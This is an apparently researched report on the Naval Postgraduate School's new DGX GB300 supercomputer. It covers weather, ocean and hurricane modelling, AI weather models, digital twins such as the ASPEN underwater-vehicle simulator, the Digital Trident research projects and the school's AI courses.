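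Forecasters usually get around this by using the fine grid only where they need it. A square 800 km on a side covers about one eight-hundredth of the Earth's surface. Forecasting that square on a grid ten times finer takes about 1.25 times as much computing as the coarse forecast for the whole planet. But the regional model needs a global model to supply the weather at its edges, and a wind of 20 meters per second crosses 800 km in 11 hours. After that, much of the air in the regional forecast has come from the global model, along with that model's errors.

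### The 50-kilometer grid

Owen told Military Times that the new computer would allow better predictions for "very localized operations", and contrasted these with "50-kilometer grids". All leading global models in 2026 use finer grids than that. Of the ten physics models that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe, Brazil's has the coarsest grid, at about 20 km.

The Navy's global model, NAVGEM, also has a finer grid than that. The Department of War's oceanography command announced in April 2020 that it had refined NAVGEM's grid from 31 km to about 19 km. The last column below applies the rule from the previous section, so it does not account for differences in layers and software.

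| Global model | Grid spacing | Time step | Work compared with a 50 km grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 9 km | 450 seconds | 177 times |
| UK Met Office | 10 by 16 km at the equator | 240 seconds | 60 times |
| NOAA, the US civilian weather agency | 13 km | 150 seconds | 53 times |
| US Air Force | 17 km | Not given | 25 times |
| US Navy (NAVGEM) | 19 km | Not given | 18 times |

The Air Force figure comes from *Assessment of Earth System Model Readiness Level for Exascale High Performance Computing* (2025), a report by ICAMS, the council that coordinates US weather agencies. The Air Force also runs regional forecasts at 4 and 1.5 km. NOAA has a 3 km model for North America and planned to introduce a successor with the same grid spacing in 2026, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026).

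Owen may have been thinking of NAVGEM's published output, which AmeriGEOSS, a public data catalog, lists on a half-degree grid (about 55 km). His broader point is sound, because a model needs several grid boxes to represent a feature properly. A 19 km grid therefore blurs anything much smaller than 100 km, including the wind in a particular strait. But the fair comparison for a new local forecast is an existing regional model with a grid of a few kilometers.

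The Navy has been trying to replace NAVGEM for years. Naval Research Laboratory's *NEPTUNE* (2022) shows a sample forecast from the planned successor on an 8 km grid, which would take about 13 times as much computation as the present grid. At an American Meteorological Society meeting in 2019, the developers were aiming for a global grid spacing of less than 5 km by about 2025. DVIDS reported that NEPTUNE would enter service in 2022, Doyle later gave the date as 2024 in a presentation, and in May 2025 ICAMS still called it the Navy's "future" system. A promising result from NPS could take similarly long to reach a ship.

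### The ocean

The Navy needs to know the conditions below the ocean's surface as well as above it. Temperature and salinity change the speed of sound in water and so bend its path, which affects how far away sonar can detect a submarine. Ocean models work much like weather models, with salinity in place of humidity, but they need finer grids because ocean eddies are much smaller than storms.

The Navy's coupled system, Navy ESPC, simulates the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice together. Its ocean component has 41 layers and a grid spacing of 1/25 of a degree, or about 4.4 km at the equator, according to HYCOM, the group that develops it. The atmosphere's grid spacing is still 19 km. Version 2 adds waves on a grid of about 14 km. The Naval Research Laboratory says this version produces a 16-day forecast every day and entered service in August 2024. The Joint Typhoon Warning Center uses the system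 to predict where tropical cyclones will form, according to Rushley (2025), and the National Ice Center uses it to plan polar missions.

Pugh told NVIDIA that the school needed to understand "the atmosphere, the sea surface, subsurface and seabed". The subsurface is the hardest of these to check. Satellites measure the height and temperature of the sea surface, but below it forecasters depend on scattered floats, ships and underwater vehicles. An AI model trained on reconstructions of the deep ocean would learn the errors of the physics model that filled the gaps between measurements, and researchers would have few measurements to help them find those errors.

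### Simulating a hurricane on GPUs

The school's web page on the DGX GB300 shows a picture of a simulated tropical cyclone, from research by NPS, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Nvidia. The researchers did that work on Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer, before the new machine arrived.

*A GPU-accelerated simulation of rapid intensification of a tropical cyclone* (Kang, Giraldo and Camp, 2025) studies storms whose winds strengthen by about 30 knots (15 meters per second) within 24 hours. These storms are dangerous because a town or fleet may have prepared only for a weaker one. Frank Giraldo is a mathematician at NPS, Soonpil Kang was a researcher there before moving to Livermore, and Seth Camp works for Nvidia.

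Their program, xNUMA, is a light version of NUMA, the atmospheric model on which the Navy is building NEPTUNE. It divides the air into blocks and describes the wind and temperature inside each block with polynomials, usually of the fifth degree. This method smooths out swirling motion less than simpler ones do. To move the program to GPUs, the team added OpenACC directives, which mark the loops in the code that a GPU should run. The same code also runs on CPUs.

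The simulation covered a box 800 km on each side and 20 km high. It began with an idealized vortex whose strongest wind was 21.5 meters per second, 50 km from the center. The team then added heat where a research aircraft's radar had indicated it during Hurricane Guillermo in 1997, using 11 snapshots over six hours. In a real storm, this heat comes from water vapor condensing into cloud. The team ran the simulation in half-second steps at horizontal grid spacings of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 km.

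The average wind around the storm rose by more than 20 meters per second in six hours, well past the usual threshold. This increase hardly changed on grids finer than 2 km. The single strongest wind varied more from grid to grid, so a 2 km grid may not be fine enough to forecast the peak gust.

The simulation shows how a vortex responds to known heating, but not that xNUMA can predict rapid intensification, because a forecaster would not have the radar measurements in advance. The model also had no moisture and no background wind, which can tear a storm apart. Kang and colleagues plan to add clouds and rain and to start from observations of real storms.

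Their speed test used the 2 km grid:

| | 128 CPU cores | Four Nvidia A100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 5.563 seconds | 0.536 seconds |
| Energy per step | 3,115 joules | 643 joules |
| Time for the six-hour storm, at this speed | 67 hours | 6.4 hours |

The GPUs were 10.4 times as fast and used 4.84 times less energy. NCSA's *Modeling Rapid Intensification of a Tropical Cyclone with GPUs* quotes Kang as saying they were about five times as fast, which matches the energy figure, so the two may have been mixed up. The energy comparison somewhat favors the GPUs because it uses the chips' maximum rated power instead of measurements and leaves out the CPU that has to run alongside the GPUs. Adding 280 watts for that CPU would reduce the energy advantage to about 3.9 times.

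Even the GPU version ran slightly slower than real time, so four A100s could not have produced a useful forecast. But the program can run on many more GPUs. The team ran the half-kilometer grid on 64, close to the 72 in the Monterey system, and the time per step leveled off as they increased the number of GPUs and the problem size together.

### Learning the weather from past weather

AI weather models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of motion. Most are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. During training, the model receives the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state six hours later. To make a ten-day forecast, the trained model makes 40 predictions in a row, using each as the input for the next.

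These models have improved very quickly. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) describes a "dramatic reverse" between two sets of tests. AI models were far weaker than physics models in the set from 2020, but Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather did very well against ECMWF's best physics model in the later set. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found that models based directly on GraphCast had temperature errors similar to those of ECMWF's physics model, while ECMWF's own AI model had smaller errors.

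NOAA put a group of AI models into service in December 2025. One of them produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting states or model settings, which shows how uncertain the outcome is. ForecastWatch reports that this AI ensemble stays accurate for 18 to 24 hours longer than NOAA's physics-based ensemble and needs 9% of the computing power. An ensemble combining the two was better than either.

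The low errors partly reflect how developers train the models. Suppose a storm brings winds of 30 meters per second to one town while neighboring towns have winds of 10. A forecast that puts the storm one town too far east is wrong by 20 in two towns, for a total squared error of 800. A forecast with no storm is wrong by 20 in one town, for a total of 400. Training that minimizes squared error therefore favors a smooth forecast whenever the position of a storm is uncertain.

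McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found this smoothing in every AI model they tested. By day ten, the models' high-altitude winds varied too little at scales below about 2,000 km. The Chinese weather service's model had the smallest temperature errors after day seven, but achieved this by removing detail it could not predict. The comparison also cites research showing that AI models predict the tracks of tropical cyclones well but make the storms too weak, which is a problem for captains, who need to know a storm's strength as well as its track. HSToday's *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that NOAA's administrator promised better "large-scale weather and tropical tracks" from the agency's new models.

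Five of the six AI models in the comparison have grids of about 28 km, coarser than NAVGEM's. A second model has to add local detail to the forecast. NVIDIA's *Power Tool* says that its CorrDiff model turns 25 km forecasts into 2 km ones 1,000 times faster than conventional methods. This is the company's own figure and does not include training time. Such a model learns fine detail from existing high-resolution simulations, so if none exist for a coast, someone has to run the physics model there first.

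Hybrid forecasts are another way to reduce smoothing. They run a physics model but nudge its largest weather patterns, those more than 2,000 or 2,500 km across, toward an AI forecast. The physics model fills in the storms and fronts. In the comparison, hybrids from Canada and Britain roughly matched the accuracy of ECMWF's physics model and kept most of the realistic detail.

### What suits the DGX GB300

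AI weather models suit the machine best. They train well in FP16 and FP32, and are small enough for a university-sized group to experiment with. Google DeepMind reported that training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 of its TPU v4 chips. Based on memory bandwidth and FP16 speed, the rack in Monterey could train it in about two days if the software ran equally well. Smaller projects need far less computing power. *Tropical Cyclone Forecasting via Latent Rectified Flow using Satellite Imagery* (2026) presents a model that forecasts a cyclone nine hours ahead on a single ordinary GPU. The model placed storms within 62 km on average, but it also blurred their texture, and its ensembles underestimated the uncertainty.

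Physics models suit the rack less well because its FP64 speed is very low, and Kang and colleagues ran all their tests in FP64. Their most demanding routine reached at most 12.3% of an A100's measured maximum, or about 900 billion operations per second. Memory speed usually limits weather code, and each GPU in Monterey can read its memory about five times as fast as an A100. But each can do only about 1,400 billion FP64 operations per second, so it could run the routine at most 1.5 times as fast as the A100, a chip from 2020. It would probably do worse, since programs rarely reach the maximum.

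The previous model, the GB200, has enough FP64 circuits to avoid this limit. NUMA sped up 1.4 times from the A100 to the H100, and in 2025 ICAMS, whose contributors included Giraldo, expected it to keep speeding up on Blackwell chips. Nvidia's changes to the Blackwell Ultra have made that much less likely for FP64 code.

The solution is to use fewer bits per number, but this makes rounding coarser. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, neighboring FP32 numbers are about 0.00003 degrees apart, far less than the error of an ordinary thermometer. In FP16 they are 0.25 degrees apart, so if the air warms by 0.01 degrees at each step, the computer rounds each change away and the stored temperature never rises.

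FP32 has worked well in real forecasts. In 2017 Filip Váňa and colleagues at ECMWF and Oxford reported that running ECMWF's model mostly in FP32 cut computing time by about 40% with almost no loss of quality. ECMWF adopted FP32 for its daily forecasts in 2021 and used the savings to add layers to its ensemble. FP16 is still experimental for physics models. Milan Klöwer and colleagues showed in 2022 that a simple ocean-like simulation could run almost four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, but they had to rescale the numbers and keep track of the rounding errors.

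If xNUMA used FP32, each number would take half the memory and the arithmetic limit would be 60 times higher. The routine above could then run up to ten times as fast as on an A100 in FP64. The program already stores temperature and density as small differences from a reference state, which reduces rounding errors. Its developers would still need to simulate the same storm in both formats and check that the results differ no more than they would after a tiny change in the starting wind.

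The supercomputer is too slow for global forecasting with kilometer-scale detail in either format. ICAMS describes a Department of Energy model with a 3.25 km grid that simulated 132 days of weather per day on 6,144 A100s. At the same speed per GPU, 72 A100s would simulate about a day and a half of weather per day, so a ten-day forecast would take almost a week. Even if the newer GPUs were ten times as fast, the forecast would take more than 15 hours, while ICAMS's target for daily forecasting is 80 minutes.

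NPS could do more with regional simulations in FP32 and with AI models trained on them. It could also help move NEPTUNE to GPUs. The Naval Research Laboratory says it designed NEPTUNE for both CPUs and GPUs, but ICAMS describes it as running on CPUs. The work on xNUMA is useful preparation because xNUMA and NEPTUNE share a core.

### How a naval user would judge a forecast

A ship's weather officer would start by checking the forecast's error against observations the model did not use, such as readings from buoys, balloons and other ships. The bias, or average error, shows whether the forecast is usually too windy or too calm. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more. Comparing a forecast with the same center's starting data is less convincing because both may have the same faults, so McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues use data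 from five centers.

The new model then has to outperform the Navy's existing models for the same places and times. A 2 km AI forecast for a harbor should be compared with the best regional model's forecast, and it should arrive in time to be useful. An AI model must also be tested on a period after its training data ends. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues chose 2024 for their tests because many AI models had been trained on data up to 2022.

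A model's average accuracy over a year is a poor measure of how well it predicts rare storms. In a hypothetical set of 300 cyclone forecasts, 15 are followed by rapid intensification. A model that never predicts rapid intensification would be right 95% of the time. A second model that catches nine of the 15 cases but raises 12 false alarms would be right only 94% of the time, yet it is the only one that would ever warn a fleet. Officers therefore need to see the hits, misses and false alarms separately.

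The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what they cost. If moving ships out of port costs $2 million and staying through a severe storm would cause $40 million in damage, leaving makes financial sense whenever the chance of that storm is above 5%. This rule works only if the probabilities are reliable, meaning that storms given a 5% chance arrive about one time in 20. An ensemble with too little spread is unreliable because its probabilities are too close to zero or 100%.

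Fifteen storms are also too few to support a firm conclusion. A model that detects 60% of such cases in the long run could easily detect from 5 to 13 of them by chance. NPS would need storms from several seasons and more than one ocean before it could tell the Navy that a new model predicts rapid intensification better than the old one.

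## Building digital twins of naval environments and equipment

Weather and ocean models predict the conditions a mission will face. Planners also need to know how a particular vehicle, weapon or power network will perform in those conditions. NPS hopes digital twins can help.

Unlike an ordinary simulation, a digital twin is continually corrected using measurements from the specific object or place it represents. For example, a twin might predict that an underwater vehicle will use 60% of its battery in three hours. If measurements show that it used 66%, the twin's software might attribute the difference to growth on the hull, increase the drag in the model, and cut the predicted endurance from 5 hours to about 4.5.

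Many people use the term "digital twin" loosely. MeriTalk, in its coverage of NPS, applies it to detailed virtual models in general. Shephard Media's *Integer Technologies completes at-sea testing of UUV digital twin prototype* describes a stricter version. Integer Technologies put one twin aboard a REMUS 100, a torpedo-shaped survey vehicle, and another at an operations center, and tested the system at sea.

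At NPS, the microgrid project comes closest to the strict definition of a digital twin, because readings from a power network's meters can be used to correct the model. A missile project partly meets the definition. ASPEN, the best documented of the school's "digital twins", is so far a simulator.

### How ASPEN works

ASPEN (Advanced Simulation for Planning and Enhanced Navigation) lets the software that steers an underwater vehicle practice without risking the vehicle. In July 2026 Nvidia credited NPS with developing it through a partnership with MITRE, but Nvidia's 2025 announcement and the undated *ASPEN Overview*, a guide for NPS users, both name MITRE as the developer.

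MITRE built ASPEN on Omniverse, which combines 3D objects into a shared scene. Isaac Sim, Nvidia's simulator for robots, runs inside Omniverse and calculates how things move, when they collide and what a camera would see. MITRE added the simulated ocean and vehicles. The *Technical Architecture Guide* lists physics models for the REMUS 100, the larger REMUS 600, the IVER 3 and the BlueROV2, a small craft with eight thrusters. A fifth vehicle, the Slocum glider, has a 3D shape but no physics model.

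To set up a mission, ASPEN takes seafloor depth from surveys, and temperature, salinity and currents from ocean models. It converts positions to meters and divides the water into cubes called voxels. A block of sea 10 km square and 200 m deep has 20 billion voxels if each is a meter wide. Storing the temperature, salinity and three components of the current for each, at four bytes per number, would take 400 GB, more than one GPU in Monterey can hold.

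Nvidia's fVDB software solves this by storing only the voxels that are needed. If ten vehicles each need a cube of water 200 m on a side, the same data takes up 1.6 GB. The GPU can look up the conditions at any point in those cubes within microseconds.

Once the seafloor and vehicles are in place, ASPEN repeats a cycle, typically 60 times per simulated second. It looks up the water conditions around each vehicle. The guidance software compares the vehicle's position with the next waypoint and sets the steering. The physics model adds up thrust, drag, buoyancy and current to calculate the new position. Then the simulated sensors take readings, with random errors added. These sensors include sonar, a depth gauge, a camera and an inertial unit, which estimates position from the vehicle's motion and becomes less accurate over time.

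The practice is useful for learning to handle currents, for example. A vehicle moving at 1.5 meters per second across a current of 0.5 meters per second will drift 300 meters off course in ten minutes unless it points about 19° upstream. A researcher could have an AI agent learn this correction by trial and error, with rewards for reaching waypoints and penalties for collisions and wasted energy. ASPEN has the software connections for such training, but the researcher still has to design the rewards and train the agent.

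For sonar, an add-on called Bellhop calculates how water bends the path of sound. According to *Getting Started with ASPEN*, users can leave it out, which is reasonable for testing steering but not long-range sonar.

MITRE compares its systems with real-world behavior in the BlueTech Lab, an indoor pool. NVIDIA reports that data from the pool helps validate vehicles and their actions in water. A pool is good for measuring thrust, drag and turning, but it cannot reproduce a tide, a kilometer-long sound path or the pressure at 300 m. Neither MITRE nor NPS appears to have published how far ASPEN's predictions differ from the pool test results.

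When visitors ask how accurate the physics is, the *ASPEN Demo Playbook* suggests answering that each vehicle has more than 37 parameters and that ASPEN uses the same physics engine as Nvidia's program for self-driving cars. This answer describes how detailed the model is, but not its accuracy, which would be given as an error in meters.

ASPEN also has a control screen that shows vehicles crossing a nautical chart, losing battery charge and dropping out of contact. When MITRE's software reached NPS, the screen still ran on invented data because the link to Isaac Sim was unfinished. ASPEN can exchange commands with a real BlueROV2 through ROS 2, a widely used set of robotics software. Researchers would have a digital twin of the vehicle if they also used its measurements to correct its model.

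### Which parts need the GB300

A laptop costing about $4,500 can run ASPEN. According to the guides' estimates, one GPU with ray-tracing circuits can simulate 10 to 20 vehicles in real time, and the DGX GB300 could handle hundreds. The rack would help most with large batches of missions. A thousand one-hour missions with ten vehicles each would take almost six weeks on one such GPU, but 14 hours on 72 GPUs of the same speed.

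But Isaac Sim may not run properly on the rack. It needs GPUs with RT cores, circuits that help create images by tracing rays of light. Nvidia's *Isaac Sim Requirements* excludes GPUs without them, such as the A100 and H100, and this restriction remains in version 6.0.1. A table by the reseller pi3g, *NVIDIA DGX Spark / GB10 price and feature comparison*, lists no RT cores for the desktop version of the GB300. The GPUs in Monterey almost certainly lack them too, since Nvidia designs these chips for AI, not graphics.

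The rack's CPUs could also cause compatibility problems because they use the ARM instruction set, while most desktop computers use x86. The *Hardware Guide* warns of "compatibility unknowns" with ARM on the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop, but has no such warning for the GB300.

NPS could still use the rack for ASPEN. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Isaac Sim A100 & apptainer/singularity support?*, one user reported running Isaac Sim on A100s despite the official restriction. The vehicle physics, fVDB lookups and AI training can all use ordinary GPU circuits. NPS could create the camera images on its older Dell clusters, whose L40S GPUs have RT cores, and use the rack for the rest. MITRE has divided its work in a similar way. According to Nvidia, a DGX system trains MITRE's models, and a separate group of computers in Virginia runs Omniverse.

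| Task | Suitable computer |
|---|---|
| One student's mission with a few vehicles | Laptop with an RTX GPU |
| Camera images for training | Dell clusters with L40S GPUs |
| Training AI agents, and thousands of missions without camera images | DGX GB300, if the software works on it |
| Steering and reading sensors at sea | Nvidia Jetson computer aboard the vehicle |

The vehicle needs its own computer because radio waves barely penetrate seawater and underwater sound carries little data. A trained steering program can be small enough to run on a Jetson, even if training it required a much larger machine.

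### The Digital Trident projects

The Digital Trident AI Challenge supports a wider range of work. The Naval Postgraduate School Foundation's *Naval Postgraduate School receives funding to accelerate AI for national security challenges* (2025) announced the first winners on 28 August. Seven of 38 proposals won, sharing $825,000, an average of about $118,000 per team.

#### A missile seeker and its twin

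One project combines a digital twin in Omniverse with an AI seeker for a low-cost missile. The seeker is the sensor and software that find the target in the last part of the flight.

Maj. Dillon Pierce, a Marine engineer at the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), had already built and flown a cheap guided missile for his doctorate. One test flight in Mojave, California, checked the autopilot, according to NPS. The work continued with money from the Office of Naval Research, as *Embedded Capability Development* (Pierce and Reasonover, 2026) describes. The government keeps its own complete design, including circuit boards and flight software, so that it does not depend on one manufacturer. Companies develop their prototypes alongside the government's design.

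Pierce's team writes the missile's flight software as a diagram in Simulink, an engineering program that turns the diagram into code for the missile. The team can then run the software in a simulation of the missile's movement and rotation. The software and simulation are more closely connected than in earlier versions, which lets the engineers check the effects of navigation errors and delays before a flight.

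A missile flying at 250 meters per second travels 25 meters in the tenth of a second its software takes to process an image. In a seeker simulation, the computer draws what the camera would see, the seeker locates the target, the guidance software commands a turn, and the simulation moves the missile before drawing the next image. If the simulation leaves out this processing delay, a seeker that hits every simulated target could miss real ones.

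In one design that Pierce and Reasonover discuss, the launcher loads the target data before firing. The missile receives no updates in flight and relies on its own seeker at the end of the flight. Alternatively, someone can keep a laser pointed at the target throughout the flight. This requires different missile equipment and a clear view of the target.

A missile flies only once, so engineers cannot keep correcting a digital twin of it for long. They can use each test flight to correct their model of the design, so the project only partly meets the strict definition of a digital twin.

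Pierce told MeriTalk that AI-assisted modeling could make missiles "orders of magnitude" cheaper without changing their function, but he gave no prices. NPS and the Office of Naval Research also ran a missile design competition, won by the defense company Anduril. According to GovCIO Media's *New NPS Challenge Aims to Rewrite How the Military Builds Missiles*, the organizers asked for a design method rather than hardware, with the aim of using 3D printing and off-the-shelf parts.

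#### Keeping a laser on its target

Another team is working on automatic control of high-energy lasers. A laser weapon has to keep heating the same spot until the target fails, which can take seconds. Turning the beam by about 0.0003 degrees moves it 1 cm at a distance of 2 km. A drone crossing at 20 meters per second moves 20 cm every hundredth of a second, and the air between the laser and the drone bends and blurs the beam.

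The control software has to recognize the drone, work out which way it is facing, choose a vulnerable spot and keep the beam there as the drone turns. Brij Agrawal's group at NPS had worked on this problem before the challenge, training image-recognition software with pictures of a miniature Reaper drone. Engineers could use the DGX GB300 to train such software on many more images, including some with simulated turbulence. During an engagement, the software would have to run on a computer beside the laser, because sending each image to Monterey and waiting for a result would take too long.

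This is not a digital twin in itself. A simulation that engineers correct with measurements from one particular laser could become one.

#### A base's power network

The third project to involve a digital twin or a detailed simulation is Van Bossuyt's work on microgrids, which can include generators, solar panels and batteries. Van Bossuyt, Mesmer and colleagues (2024) also replied to a federal request for advice on research priorities for digital twins, in *Request for Information on the National Digital Twins R&D Strategic Plan*.

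Suppose a base has a battery rated at 2 megawatt-hours and essential equipment that draws 500 kilowatts. At its rated capacity, the battery can run that equipment for four hours after the main grid fails. If readings from ordinary use suggest that age has reduced the capacity to 1.6 megawatt-hours, the digital twin shortens the estimate to 3.2 hours. The operators then know they must start a generator 48 minutes sooner.

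The twin can also simulate failures that would be too disruptive to test on a working base, such as losing a generator on the hottest day of the year. Simulating a single microgrid rarely requires a supercomputer, but the DGX GB300 could test thousands of combinations of weather, damage and demand. NPS has not publicly named a base that supplies the twin with live meter readings, so the project may still be using recorded or simulated data.

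#### The other four teams

The BOMA NIX team uses AI and passive sensors, which emit no signals, to detect uncrewed vehicles at sea. Lt. Cmdr. Max Leutermann, a student on the team, told the Naval Postgraduate School that the funding could pay for high-end GPUs, rugged computers or outside design work. Another team wants to keep an uncrewed aircraft flying long enough to circle the world. A third is developing small AI models for aircraft maintenance.

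The last team is working on a terahertz camera to watch the upper atmosphere. The camera detects radiation between microwaves and infrared, and the project supports Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense system. *NPS Meyer Scholar on the Forefront of Golden Dome Technology* (Adames, 2025) describes a student's thesis on planning and assigning the camera's observations. The camera is expected to fly on the International Space Station in late 2027, more than a year after the one-year challenge was due to end.

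### Weapons research and the launch publicity

The July announcements emphasized weather, cybersecurity and disaster response, but two of the seven first-round projects develop weapons, and the terahertz camera supports missile defense. None of the seven focuses mainly on disaster response, although a resilient microgrid would help a base after an earthquake.

The second round of projects focuses even more on combat. The NPS Foundation lists nine projects for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Pierce's new project is a 2.75-inch interceptor to shoot down drones. Another helps plan attacks that combine weapons from several services, and a third deals with information warfare. Weather is included only to help plan long drone flights.

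The school was open about its military purpose. Its press release quoted Paparo on "decision superiority" and described the computer as a tool for defense research. But nothing in the list of uses suggested that the associated funding had already gone to a missile and a laser.

Owen told the Naval Postgraduate School that officers must understand these technologies well enough to "apply them ethically", which is the school's stated position on responsible use. Nextgov repeated the statement. It is a teaching goal and does not establish which weapons projects may use the machine or who reviews those projects.

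The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is more specific, requiring designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If the missile seeker picks its own target from several objects, rather than only following one that a person has chosen, it would normally need a review by senior officials before development.

### Which projects use the GB300 itself

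No public account shows that any of these projects has run on the DGX GB300. The first-round teams should have nearly finished their year by the time the school commissioned it. Pierce and Reasonover mention using Simulink and related engineering software for their simulation, which can run on much smaller computers.

ASPEN is the clearest intended user. The playbook calls it a "flagship use case" for the machine, but that description predates the computer's arrival, and the RT-core problem may have delayed the plan. Second-round teams are better placed to use it because the rack was running before their funding year began. One of them is building a group of AI agents to play Chinese decision-makers in wargames, and the machine would suit that work well if the agents use large language models.

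### How a twin goes wrong

A model may leave out something that matters. If barnacles or a trailing cable increase a vehicle's drag by 20%, the vehicle moves about 9% more slowly at the same thrust, because drag rises with the square of speed. A 10 km trip planned at 1.5 meters per second then takes 2 hours and 2 minutes instead of 1 hour and 51 minutes. The delay may be harmless on a survey, but a vehicle with exactly two hours of battery life would run out of power before finishing the trip.

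Measurements can show the error without showing its cause. The vehicle that used 66% of its battery might have a dirty hull, a worn battery or a faulty meter. If the software attributes the error to the hull when the battery is at fault, its predictions may look right until the vehicle changes speed.

Coarse data and old data cause different errors. The *ASPEN Glossary* gives the grid spacing of HYCOM, one of its ocean data sources, as about 0.08 degrees, or 9 km. One grid cell of that size can cover an entire harbor. Tidal currents in many places reverse about every six hours, so a vehicle that uses the morning's current data in the afternoon may steer the wrong way.

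An attacker could also alter the meter readings sent to a microgrid twin, which would then update itself to match the false data. Comparing readings from independent meters can expose the tampering, because the power flowing into a part of the network must equal the power flowing out, apart from small losses.

### From simulated to real water

AI agents can also learn skills that work only in the simulator. Researchers reduce this risk by randomly changing the vehicle's weight, drag, thrust and other properties during training, a technique called domain randomization. The agent then has to learn a method that works for many sets of values.

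In two recent studies, agents trained in a simulator for only minutes were able to control real underwater vehicles. In *Learning to Swim*, which Levi Cai, Kevin Chang and Yogesh Girdhar presented in 2025, the agent performed about as well as a controller that engineers had tuned by hand, with no further training in water. *Sim2Swim*, by Norwegian researchers, reduced the training to three minutes. In pool trials, its agent followed paths and turned in all directions, even after the researchers changed the vehicle's configuration.

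Neither result required a supercomputer. Another 2025 project, MarineGym, reached 250,000 simulation steps per second on one mid-range gaming GPU. At 60 steps per simulated second, that would give an agent more than an hour of simulated practice every real second. These simulators are fast partly because they model mainly the forces on the vehicle and leave out most of the ocean. The DGX GB300 would be more useful for simulating fleets of vehicles or training agents that must interpret complicated sensor data.

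Sensors are harder to simulate than steering. *OceanSim* (2025) presents an underwater simulator that also uses Isaac Sim. Its developers wanted to simulate sonar better, since an earlier simulator, UNavSim, could not simulate imaging sonar or the acoustic instruments that measure a vehicle's speed over the seafloor. *SMaRCSim* (2025) describes saving computing power by mixing levels of detail in one mission. For example, a researcher could simulate one vehicle's sonar closely and represent the rest of the fleet as moving points.

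NPS could measure the gap between simulation and reality on its own equipment. *Thesis Topics*, a list of 25 ideas for students who use ASPEN, suggests training an agent in simulation, running it on a BlueROV2 and comparing the results. It also suggests building a digital twin of Monterey Bay and checking it against real observations.

### Tests for a twin

The basic test of a digital twin is to record its predictions before collecting the measurements. For an underwater vehicle, researchers could predict the track, battery use and surfacing point for 20 new missions. If they adjust the model after seeing the results, they should not count those missions as successes.

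A twin should also predict more accurately than a simpler model. If a simulation without live data predicts the surfacing point to within 80 m and the twin predicts it to within 75 m, the live connection may not be worth maintaining. If the twin gives a zone where each vehicle has a 90% chance of surfacing, those zones need checking too, and about 18 of the 20 vehicles should surface inside them.

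A trained agent's success in simulation needs to be compared with its success in real water. Suppose an agent completes 95% of simulated missions and 14 out of 20 real ones. Its true success rate in real water could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Twenty trials are too few to give a precise rate, but the whole range is below 95%, which shows that the simulator is too easy.

The same approach works for the other projects, with different measurements. Missile engineers can record their prediction before a flight and test the seeker on real images from places that were not in its training data. A base can disconnect its microgrid from the main grid during a planned exercise and compare how long the battery lasts with the twin's estimate. The operators should also deliberately cut off some meter readings to check that the twin widens its range of estimates and warns them that its data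 are out of date.

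## Teaching officers to use AI and to judge it

Officers will have to decide when to trust the forecasts, digital twins and language models that such projects produce. NPS teaches AI in programs ranging from short workshops to a one-year master's degree, and little of that teaching needs a supercomputer.

### The degree and the shorter courses

NPS announced its Master of Science in Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and the first students began in July 2026. *Naval Postgraduate School Unveils AI Master's Degree Program* (Edwards, 2026) reported in May that the first group would be 20 sailors and Marines from Naval Information Forces, the command that sponsors the pilot. By the ribbon-cutting, Military Times counted 11 students, and no public account explains the difference.

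In its curriculum guide, the Naval Postgraduate School (2025) asks applicants for a bachelor's degree in computer science or a related field, above-average grades in mathematics and at least one course in AI. People with other technical degrees can apply if they can document experience in subjects such as programming, linear algebra, probability and networking, but they may need an extra quarter to catch up.

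The guide describes the degree as four quarters and 21 courses, but its timetable lists 17 courses in those quarters. The total reaches 21 only if the four refresher courses are included. The 2026 group had no refresher quarter, so its students will probably take 17.

The courses cover deep learning, language systems, computer vision, robotics and "AI on the Edge" (running AI on small devices in the field). Students also take courses in trustworthy AI and attacks on machine learning, and take part in a hackathon where teams quickly build a prototype. They finish with a thesis or a one-quarter project.

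| Program | Length | Who can take it | Main skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI master's degree | Four quarters in Monterey | People with a computing background | Building AI |
| Computer science master's with AI specialization | Eight quarters, 36 courses | A broader range of applicants | Building AI |
| AI for Military Use certificate | Four quarters online, about 360 hours | Federal employees and contractors with any bachelor's degree | Choosing and judging AI |
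| Leading Data- and AI-enabled Organizations | Three days | Senior leaders | Directing AI projects |
| Marine Corps AI fellowship | Five months | Marines and civilian staff with a problem from their own command | Building a prototype |

The certificate requires no programming or mathematics beyond high-school algebra, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Artificial Intelligence for Military Use Certificate*. MeriTalk reported that about 400 leaders have taken the three-day course since early 2022. NPS staff also travel to Navy and Marine Corps bases to teach basic AI and how to write prompts, according to GovCIO Media's *NPS Launches Fast-Track AI Master's to Close Fleet Skills Gap*.

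Nvidia's training arm, the Deep Learning Institute, contributes toolkits for instructors. Pugh told Nvidia that the toolkits were "proving critical". But they also get future buyers used to the company's products.

The AI Task Force coordinates all this. When NPS announced the degree, it said the task force had begun in early 2025 with three lines of effort: education, problem-solving and infrastructure. The NPS Foundation now lists five: preparing a naval workforce for AI, providing secure computing, speeding up applied research and prototypes, working with other naval organizations, and supporting the priorities of the combatant commands and naval services.

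### What needs the supercomputer

Certificate students work through simple AI methods with paper and pencil. The executive course and the workshops need little more than a laptop and access to a chatbot.

The master's students need only a few GPUs. If each of the 11 students had one, they would use three of the machine's 18 trays. Perry McDowell, who leads the school's work with Omniverse, told MeriTalk that students in modeling and simulation can start on their own computers, move up to the Dell clusters, and use the DGX GB300 for the biggest problems. The same progression would suit most AI courses.

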